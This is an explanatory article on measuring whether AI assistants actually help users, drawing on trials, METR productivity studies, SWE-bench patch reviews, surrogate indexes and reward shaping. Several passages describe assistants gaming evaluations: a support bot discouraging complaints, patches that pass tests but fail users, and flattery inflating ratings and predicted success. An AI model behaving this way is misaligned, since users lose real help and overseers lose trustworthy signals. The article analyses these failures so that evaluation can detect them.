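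Participants completed ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined these into a single well-being score. About 95% of participants came back for the last survey, which paid at least £18 an hour, compared with £12 for the first.

| Result at follow-up | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
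| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the controls, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). This is unsurprising, since most people would rather talk about a hobby than a problem at work. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. A developer who measured well-being only at the end of the conversation would have concluded that asking for advice made people feel worse, without learning that the effect was temporary.

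Without a control group, the developer could not have told from a survey weeks later whether the advice worked. Three quarters of users said they had followed it. Those who did agreed more strongly, by one point out of five, that it had made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more than non-followers'. But following advice about a hobby went with the same one-point difference and at least as large a gain in well-being (0.17 more than non-followers among the controls, against 0.11 in the main comparison).

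Luettgau and colleagues offer several explanations. Acting on advice may be good for people whatever the subject. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Or people who think the researchers want good news may say that they followed the advice and that they feel better. The trial can't separate these possibilities, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to follow or ignore the advice. The wording of the question may also have created part of the gap, since someone who followed no advice would find it hard to answer yes to "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

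Without the control group, the results could also have raised a false alarm. In each condition, roughly 6% to 8% of people were noticeably worse on the depression or anxiety questionnaire by the follow-up. That is more than a hundred of the people who had received personal advice, but the rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies.

The trial gives some support for asking questions when a conversation ends. People who said at the time that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Once the researchers accounted for that intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably predict who followed it. People were somewhat more likely to follow surprising advice. A developer who wants to know what users will do might therefore learn more from asking "Do you plan to act on this?" than from a thumbs-up.

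Whether people followed the advice was not detectably related to how consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse it was, and 62% of those with very severe problems said they had followed it. A high rate of following advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good. It shows that the advice influenced what people did, which makes bad advice more dangerous.

The well-being result doesn't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none, because the trial compared advice about problems with a friendly chat that also contained some advice. The trial used a single session with GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, and one session is unlike months of regular use. A general well-being score can also miss a specific benefit. Rewriting a CV might get someone an interview but barely change their answers to ten questionnaires about mood, sleep and social life.

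### When people come back every day

Following the same people through several conversations can show changes that a single session would miss. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days. Some people talked to a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations, others to one that had a profile based on a long survey they had completed beforehand, and the rest to one that had no information about them.

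People felt closer to the model with each session, by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, and found it more useful, by 0.14 points a day on a five-point scale. Neither kind of personalisation made a detectable difference to these trends. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the change.

That is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for personalisation than for exposure. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so its small effects are well supported. They did not vary exposure, because everyone in the analysis completed all five sessions. People may have warmed to the model because they got to know it, got used to the questions, or enjoyed the later topics more. A group that had fewer conversations over the same five days would help tell these explanations apart.

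The trial also shows that a single early measurement can be misleading. After the first session, people with a personalised model were less willing to act on its advice than people without one, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile, on a seven-point scale. The memory group's model had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference there probably came from its instructions to personalise its replies. In the survey group, willingness then rose faster than in the group without personalisation, closing about half the gap by the fifth day.

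At the end, participants said whether sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, whether they regretted it, and whether they would do it again. Neither form of personalisation significantly increased regret. But the questions were about what people told the model, not what they did with its advice, and participants answered them straight after the last conversation, before they could have discovered most of the consequences. To find out whether the advice caused regret, the researchers would have had to ask about it several weeks later.

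Small changes in wording can also make a baseline hard to compare with later answers. Before the study, Akbulut and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be consulting an AI chatbot "e.g., ChatGPT, Gemini" about a personal issue. Afterwards, they asked about the chatbot people had used all week. Someone could be more comfortable with that familiar chatbot without feeling any differently about chatbots in general. The questions about human advisers kept the same wording. Comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts, which a rating of the assistant would not measure, fell among people whose model had a memory or no personal information, but comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group.

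A four-week experiment had a similar result. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. In their updated abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

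People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. A developer's own follow-up surveys would produce this kind of result, because developers can always compare heavy users with light ones, but it is very hard to interpret. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The four-week trial doesn't settle which, because everyone in it used a chatbot. It shows only that the choice of voice or topic made no detectable difference.

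### Faulty recall, good impressions and other events

Follow-up surveys usually rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Luettgau and colleagues warn that their figures for following advice may reflect faulty memory or social desirability, the tendency to answer in ways that make a good impression. Someone who told the researchers they would start exercising may not want to admit two weeks later that they didn't. This reluctance could also explain part of the link between what people intended and what they later reported.

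If both groups overstated how often they followed advice by the same amount, the comparison would not be affected. But people may feel more pressure to say they dealt with a health problem than to say they tried a new board game. If the true rates were 20 points lower than reported in the advice group and 10 points lower in the hobby group, the real difference would be about 6 points (55.6% against 49.5%) rather than 16. Random assignment would not prevent this, because it makes the groups alike at the start but doesn't affect how candidly people answer questions about different subjects.

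It helps to ask specific questions. For example, the survey can show the advice and ask what the user did about it, with "not yet" and "I was going to do that anyway" among the possible answers. For the message to the sister, the user could mark which parts of the draft they sent. It is also better to record users' expectations when the conversation ends than to ask about them weeks later, because hindsight bias can distort their memories of what they expected.

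Who sends the survey may matter too. Users will probably answer more politely if the assistant asks, in its own friendly voice, whether its advice helped than if they receive a neutral question about what happened.

Between the conversation and the survey, people change jobs, fall ill and reconcile with relatives for reasons unrelated to the assistant. With random assignment, such events are equally common in both groups on average, so they add noise to the comparison without favouring either group. It would be a mistake to reduce this noise by excluding anyone who reports a major event if the advice could have caused that event. For example, excluding a user who resigned because an assistant encouraged it would hide the kind of consequence the survey was meant to find.

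Users are therefore most useful for reporting what happened. To answer "Did the advice help?", they would have to know how their lives would have gone without the conversation, which they can't observe. They can answer "Did you send it?" and "Are you talking again?" from what they know. The developer can then estimate the effect of using one version of the assistant rather than another by comparing the answers of users randomly assigned to each. This comparison doesn't show whether either version leads to better outcomes than having no assistant.

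### Should assistants ask by default?

Anderson and colleagues want developers to make follow-ups a regular part of assistants that give personal advice. They propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode designed to serve users' long-term well-being. Users of this mode could agree to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only after showing that they were valid measures. The questions could come from established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with others about the user's particular decision.

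It is sensible to evaluate a survey question before training on the answers. If the answers mostly reflect how warmly users remember the assistant, training on them would reward the assistant for being remembered warmly. A developer could check whether the answers match things users can document, such as a returned product, and whether they are less favorable when the advice is known to have been bad.

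Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term outcomes are too noisy to use, because follow-up answers may be sparse, biased and heavily dependent on the kind of problem. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also have long-term effects on people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects.

This criticism of current practice is fair, but follow-up answers are still noisy. The British trial shows roughly how noisy they are for general well-being. Suppose one version of an assistant improved life satisfaction by 0.04 standard deviations more than another, which would be a lot for a single conversation. By the usual rule of thumb, 16/*d*², detecting the difference would take about 10,000 people in each group. A good baseline (*ρ* = 0.9) would reduce that to about 2,000. A large developer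 could manage either number when comparing two versions. But you could learn almost nothing about one conversation from one user's answer, which is a serious obstacle to training on it. Questions about the specific decision should work better, because a single conversation can change whether someone sends a message far more than it can change their satisfaction with life.

Follow-ups also raise a privacy objection, because they link an intimate conversation to what happened next, and the answers may describe someone who never agreed to take part, such as the sister. Anderson and colleagues accept the concern and call for follow-ups that are voluntary, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy by design. These limits make accurate recall somewhat harder to support, since reminding users of the advice means keeping a copy of it. One solution would be to store the advice on the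 user's own device and send the developer only the answers.

Critics may also call the idea paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, could leave it at any time, and could decide whether the assistant should simply carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. When the assistant disagreed, it would have to explain why, and the user could overrule it. The authors concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels also steer people, and say developers should have those audited too.

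The choice of follow-up question also matters. For example, a user might ask for help deciding whether to move home and care for a sick parent, and then move. Six months later, they may be exhausted and report lower life satisfaction, but still say they would do it again. An assistant trained to raise life satisfaction would learn to discourage the move. Training it on whether users stand by their decisions would avoid this problem, but it might learn to make people feel sure of whatever they had chosen.

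## When can the result of the task be checked directly?

A developer can sometimes check whether an assistant helped without asking the user, for example by running a program that the assistant was asked to fix. Task-outcome checks like this have sometimes contradicted people's opinions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time when the tools had slowed them down. At one American college, students taught by professors with high student ratings tended to do worse in later courses. But a check covers only the criteria someone has defined, so an assistant can pass it with work that nobody can use.

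### How directly a check observes success

To build a check, a developer decides what counts as success, which record would show it and when to look at that record. The checks in this table are ordered roughly from most to least direct.

| Check | What it observes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's recovery | The goal itself | Many patients recover without help |
| A bug that stays fixed | The goal, for as long as someone watches | Perhaps nobody has used that part of the program since |
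| A student's grade in a later course | Knowledge applied to new material | The later teacher affects it too |
| Code that passes tests | Behaviour in the cases somebody wrote down | The tests may miss what the user cares about |
| A support case not reopened | The absence of a further complaint | The customer may have given up |
| A purchase not returned | The absence of a complaint | Returning it may be too much trouble |

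When a check measures more directly what the user wants, its result is often harder to attribute to the assistant. A patient wants to recover, but the assistant may have had little to do with the recovery. By contrast, if a program fails its tests before the assistant's edit and passes them afterwards, the edit almost certainly made the difference, though the user may have wanted more than passing tests.

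The last two checks count a task as successful if nobody complains, which is risky when an assistant can discourage complaints. Suppose that support assistant A solves 80% of cases, and half of the customers it fails reopen theirs. Assistant B solves only 70%, but it firmly tells the customers it fails that nothing more can be done, so only a fifth of them reopen their cases. B then looks better than A, with 6% of all cases reopened compared with 10%, even though it solves fewer.

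### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known case in which opinion and outcome differed is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

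| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut an hour-long task to 48 minutes, but the measured effect implies that AI lengthened it to 71 minutes.

The measured times also came from the programmers, who may have misreported how long they spent on some tasks. The contrast is still informative because the same people gave both answers. They could report the time spent from memory, but to estimate the time saved they also had to know how long the task would have taken without AI. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI affected those times.

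Their favourable opinion may still have had a real basis. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were trading speed for ease. If they were, 71 easy minutes may have been a better experience than 60 hard ones. A high rating of the experience could then have been accurate, even though they were wrong about the time.

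### What METR has found since

The slowdown was measured with tools that are now far out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut completion time by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though either result could be due to chance.

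METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. More programmers were refusing to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If AI would save a programmer 5% of the time on eight equally long tasks and 90% on two more of the same length, the average saving is 22%, but the measured saving is only 5% if the programmer holds back those two. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

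People's own estimates are much higher. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might take ten minutes to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a day, even though they would never have thought it worth a day's work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

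Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid losing the most promising tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours. The outcome was the script's running time, so nobody had to estimate how much the assistant had helped.

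This pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI, and it doesn't test whether people still overestimate the savings. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study except its 2025 trial that had both asked people about AI's effect on their productivity and measured that effect in an experiment. The estimated and measured effects in that trial differed by about 40 percentage points. That is a good reason to distrust such estimates, but a developer can't correct today's estimates by subtracting 40 points from them.

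### More code, few more releases

Activity is another tempting substitute for an outcome because software records it automatically. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect at each stage of production.

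| Stage | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the commits figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

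Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next, and neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). For a single stage where the two have equal weight, this means

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is the stage's output, *A* is what arrives from the stage before, *H* is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling *A* while people do no more work raises *Y* by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

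The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, rather than assigning the tools at random. Someone may adopt an agent just as they begin a big project, which would inflate all the figures, but it's less obvious why that would inflate commits so much more than releases.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in the records of 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and commits by 20%. The number of resolved issues (pieces of work finished and put into use) did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether the issues had become larger, they predicted how long each would take an engineer, and found no change. But reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

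Releasing an app is also only a step towards making something useful. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps overall but no increase in their total use during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

### Teaching ratings and later grades

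Universities have relied on end-of-course ratings for decades, and a few have records good enough to compare those ratings with what students learned. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in introductory calculus took the same exams, which the professors marked jointly. Students then had to take later courses in mathematics and engineering, regardless of how they did in calculus.

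Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in later courses. Professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse later (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations.

That same professor ranked seventh for calculus results, so the exam, a task-outcome check, was no better a guide than the students' opinions. Students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards. All the professors had seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while senior ones covered the subject more broadly, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

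It is less certain that good calculus results came at the expense of later ones. Carrell and West report a rank correlation of −0.68 between the two, but the covariance in their statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which could be chance. The effects were also small, as a professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by 0.05 standard deviations. It is safer to conclude that calculus results did not show which professors prepared students well.

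*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled experiment. Students in introductory physics courses were randomly assigned to either a class where they took an active part or a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor. Both groups received the same content and handouts. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the lecture group agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", and a repeat the next semester gave the same result.

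Other evidence on whether students feel they learn more from active teaching is mixed. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these older students may be better judges of their own learning. If so, beginners' ratings of an AI tutor need more checking than experts' ratings.

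### Assistants that teach or treat

For an AI tutor, correct homework is a poor check because the assistant may have supplied the answers. A better check is for the developer to randomly assign students to different versions of the tutor, then test them some weeks later without it. The same applies to people learning at work. Scientific American reports a concern that junior programmers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to understand and finish the code they generate with it. Testing whether that code runs would not reveal the problem, but asking the programmers to repair it by hand might.

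Some medical outcomes depend more than others on the patient's account. A blood test or a return to hospital leaves a record that people's feelings about the assistant can't change. Distress leaves no such record, so even with a control group, the researchers in the breakup chatbot trial had to ask people how they felt, and anyone who liked the chatbot could have given a more hopeful answer. For conditions that consist mainly of feelings, a follow-up survey with a control group may be the closest a developer can get to a check.

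### How an assistant can pass the test and fail the user

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming assistants, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. The assistant writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written patches. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

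Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the refused patches were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem. A patch can pass a test and still fail the user. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a damaged file, and the test checks only that the crash has stopped. A patch that makes the program silently skip damaged files would pass, but a user who wanted to recover the file's contents would not even get a warning.

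The study shows that passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was acceptable. It doesn't show that assistants can't write acceptable patches, because its newest models date from 2025 and the assistants had one attempt each, without the comments that a human contributor would get. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that some check for one particular change, so they can fail a solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found an acceptable patch among the rejected ones for only 1 of 27 problems.

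Training an assistant on a narrow test makes it better at passing that test, but not necessarily better at the task. Keeping some tests out of training helps. Hidden tests can still miss the same errors, so developers should also have people inspect a random sample of the work that passed.

### What a successful result can hide

Many conversations have no agreed definition of success. If a user asks for help writing to a sister, a developer could check whether the user sent the message and whether the sister replied, but the reply might be angry. Rewarding the assistant for replies could make its advice worse, because alarming messages tend to get quick answers.

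Even when success is clear, checking the result doesn't show how long or frustrating the work was. One user might fix a bug in ten pleasant minutes and another after two hours of contradictory advice, and the tests would pass for both. Time is also easy to record, but irritation isn't, so a developer who cares about experienced value still has to ask users.

The result can also be good for the user and bad for someone else. A shopkeeper who asks for convincing fake reviews may get just what they wanted. In companies, the harm often falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 programmers in which individual output rose with AI, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. To detect such harm, the assistant's developer has to measure results for the team as well as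 for the user.

Finally, some results depend largely on the user's own effort. A student can fail an exam after excellent tutoring, and a patient can ignore a sound exercise plan. Developers can still compare two versions of an assistant fairly by randomly assigning users to them, as long as they don't adjust for how much users went on to study. A good tutor may help mainly by making people want to study more, and the adjustment would hide that benefit.

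These comparisons also need many students, because effort and luck affect results. At the Air Force Academy, taking an entire course with a clearly better professor raised later results by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small between two AI tutors would take about 6,400 students in each group, by the 16/*d*² rule, and the developer would have to wait until they had finished the later courses.

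## How can an outcome that arrives late be used to train or compare assistants?

A developer who waits for students' grades before judging an AI tutor will probably have replaced the tutor by the time the grades arrive. Late outcomes also make it hard to work out how much each earlier action contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. Someone who regrets a purchase after a month may have exchanged twenty messages with the assistant, read two reviews and listened to a friend, and the regret alone doesn't show which of these led to the purchase.

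Developers can shorten the wait for a late outcome by predicting it from early signals, and they can use similar predictions to divide credit for the outcome among the turns of a conversation. However, the predictions are based on data from past assistants, and a new assistant can raise the early signals without improving the outcome. Developers need some real late outcomes to detect this.

### Predicting the outcome from early signals

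Online platforms faced the problem of late outcomes before AI assistants did. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. They therefore rely on surrogate measures. For example, they use activity in the first week to predict activity six months later.

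Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. For an assistant, the method would work like this:

1. Take past users whose early signals and late outcomes are both known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals.
2. Randomly assign current users to the old or the new assistant, and record the same early signals.
3. Predict each current user's outcome with the model, and compare the average predictions for the two assistants.

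If *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early signals and *X* what the developer knew about the user beforehand, the surrogate index is

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

and the estimated effect of the new assistant is its average *μ* minus the old assistant's average *μ*.

This equals the true effect under three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the outcome also determines which assistant a user gets, once *X* is taken into account. Random assignment ensures this.
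- **Surrogacy.** The assistant affects the outcome only through the early signals. Among users with the same signals and background, knowing which assistant they had would not help to predict the outcome.
- **Comparability.** The same early signals predict the same outcome for current users as for past ones.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. It fails if the assistant affects the outcome in a way the signals don't capture. It can also fail if something hidden affects both the signals and the outcome. For example, motivated users may finish more tasks and also do better later. An assistant that gets everyone to finish more tasks would then improve the outcome by less than the index predicts. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to address this second problem.

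Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, using data from researchers who had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was 11.7 points over the first six quarters but later faded. Athey and colleagues fitted an index to people in three other places, using their first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. When they applied the index to Riverside, it estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points.

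The estimate depended heavily on the choice of early signals. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points. Because the nine-year outcomes were available, Athey and colleagues could also test surrogacy directly by checking whether the programme still predicted employment among people with the same early results. It clearly did when they used three quarters of data or fewer, so surrogacy failed in those cases.

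### When flattery fools the index

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users have achieved what they wanted 30 days after asking for advice. Two early signals are available: whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and whether they completed the immediate task, such as choosing a television. In the old assistant's records, the chance of success after 30 days is

10% + 40 points for a thumbs-up + 40 points for a completed task.

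A user with both signals has a 90% chance of success, and a user with neither has a 10% chance. The index therefore predicts outcomes well for the old assistant. The new assistant flatters users more, so some who would have given a thumbs-down give a thumbs-up instead, but the flattery doesn't change their chances of success. The new assistant also completes slightly fewer tasks.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
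|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 60% | 80% |
| Task completed | 60% | 55% |
| Success predicted by the index | 58% | 64% |
| Real success after 30 days | 58% | 56% |

The index puts the new assistant six points ahead, but it is actually two points behind. Surrogacy has failed because a quarter of the new assistant's thumbs-ups come from flattery, so users who give one succeed about ten points less often than the old records imply.

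The developer could expose this error by following up a random sample of the new assistant's users after 30 days and comparing their real success rate with the predicted 64%. About 300 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point error, which would give the developer reason to stop trusting the index. Showing that the new assistant is worse than the old one would take nearly 10,000 answers for each assistant, because that difference is only two points.

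Athey and colleagues recommend using several early signals, since each may capture a different route to the outcome. In their example, a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. But adding a signal can also increase the error. If ratings and task completion are unrelated in the old records, an index built on completion alone would correctly predict 58% for the old assistant and 56% for the new one. It would predict individual outcomes less well than an index that also included ratings, so a developer who chose signals only by how well they predicted past outcomes would keep the ratings and get the wrong answer.

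### How often do early results mislead?

Most participants in the workshop thought that changes rarely look good at first and then turn out to be harmful, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. They also found that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than an early measurement of the outcome itself.

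The exceptions include changes to content quality, and flattery makes a similar kind of change. Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The reassuring evidence also mostly compares early engagement with later engagement, and doesn't show that early approval predicts whether someone's life went better. And a change to an assistant is usually permanent, so it keeps affecting users after the early signals have been recorded. For example, a week of ratings can't capture the effects of six months of daily flattery.

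Using an index to train an assistant is riskier than using it to compare two finished versions, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. One workshop participant described a similar problem, in which activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 in past experiments, but a team could raise day-7 activity just by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments, and that a surrogate learned from one kind of change may be misleading for another.

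### Updating the forecast as results arrive

A developer can use the partial results that arrive each day instead of relying on a one-week signal or waiting two months for the full outcome. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) used such partial results to recommend new podcasts at Spotify. They wanted to find shows that people would return to on many of the 59 days after first listening. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, so it has to balance trying uncertain options against using the best one found so far.

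Theirs starts with a forecast for each show, based on how earlier shows performed. The records also reveal how closely each day's listening is related to later listening, which determines how far each new result should move the forecast. With a single early result, the update is

new forecast = old forecast + *k* × (early result − expected early result),

where *k* is the covariance between early and final results across past options, divided by the variance of the early results, including noise.

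Suppose a developer uses the same method to choose among versions of an assistant. Across past versions, the true first-week and 30-day success rates each had a standard deviation of 4 points, and their correlation was 0.75, so their covariance is 12. Sampling noise adds 4 to the first-week variance of 16, so *k* = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. If a new version does 5 points better than expected in its first week, its 30-day forecast rises by 3 points. Later results then raise or lower the forecast.

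To choose a show, the algorithm draws one plausible value for each from its current forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain forecast therefore still gets a chance, while one that is almost certainly worse gets few. (This method is called Thompson sampling.)

McDonald and colleagues simulated six months of recommendations using real listening records from 200 shows. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day learned quickly but settled on mediocre shows. Another that waited for complete results had nothing to learn from for the first 60 days. A third that used partial results performed almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm given all 60 days of results immediately. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows in how often people returned, and a month explained 95%.

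Spotify then tested the forecasts in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users, described in a longer *Impatient Bandits* paper (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025). The comparison system learned only from complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the system that also used partial results produced over 50% more days of listening per recommendation shown. Across all shows the gain was 7%, although people discovered slightly fewer new shows. Spotify left out the deliberate exploration, so the experiment tested only the forecasting.

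The method depends heavily on its starting assumptions, which come from past shows. In simulations without that information, it did about as badly as waiting for complete results. This dependence also means that a flattering assistant could mislead the method, because the assistant's good first week would look like those of earlier, more honest versions. Unlike a fixed surrogate, however, the method would lower its forecast if results in the third and fourth weeks were disappointing.

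### Sharing one result among many turns

To train on the real outcome once it is known, a developer has to decide which turns deserve the credit. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares several simple methods. The standard one gives every part of the conversation the same final reward, so a careless claim in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the question that made it succeed. Another splits the reward among the turns at random, and a third has a separate model judge how much each turn contributed.

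Another approach is to estimate how each turn changed the conversation's likely outcome. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) does this for clarifying questions by simulating possible continuations, as Wu and colleagues did with CollabLLM. A value model makes a similar estimate without simulation. The developer cuts off old conversations with known outcomes at different points and trains the model to predict the outcome from the part before the cut.

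The developer can then turn the predictions into rewards for single turns by potential-based reward shaping. If *r*ₜ is the original reward at turn *t* and Φₜ is the predicted outcome after that turn, the new reward is

*r*′ₜ = *r*ₜ + Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁.

(A developer who discounts later rewards by a factor *γ* per turn would use *γ*Φₜ instead of Φₜ.) A turn gains reward when it raises the predicted outcome Φ and loses reward when it lowers it. The developer sets Φ to 0 before the first turn and after the last, so when the new rewards are added up, each prediction is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the original reward *R*.

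In this example, a television turns out to lack 8K resolution, so *R* = 0. The table shows the rewards from a good value model and from one that a confident tone can fool.

| Turn | Good model: prediction | Reward | Fooled model: prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which features matter | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Says a set is 8K without checking | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Closes the conversation; the purchase later fails | set to 0 | −0.3 | set to 0 | −0.9 |
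| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The good model assigns part of the penalty to the unchecked claim. The fooled model rewards the claim and penalizes the closing turn, which will slow learning. But the total reward is the same, so shaping doesn't change which conversations score best or which behavior is best in the long run. This protects training only if the algorithm counts the rewards that follow a turn as well as the turn's own reward. Otherwise, the fooled model would teach the assistant to make confident claims.

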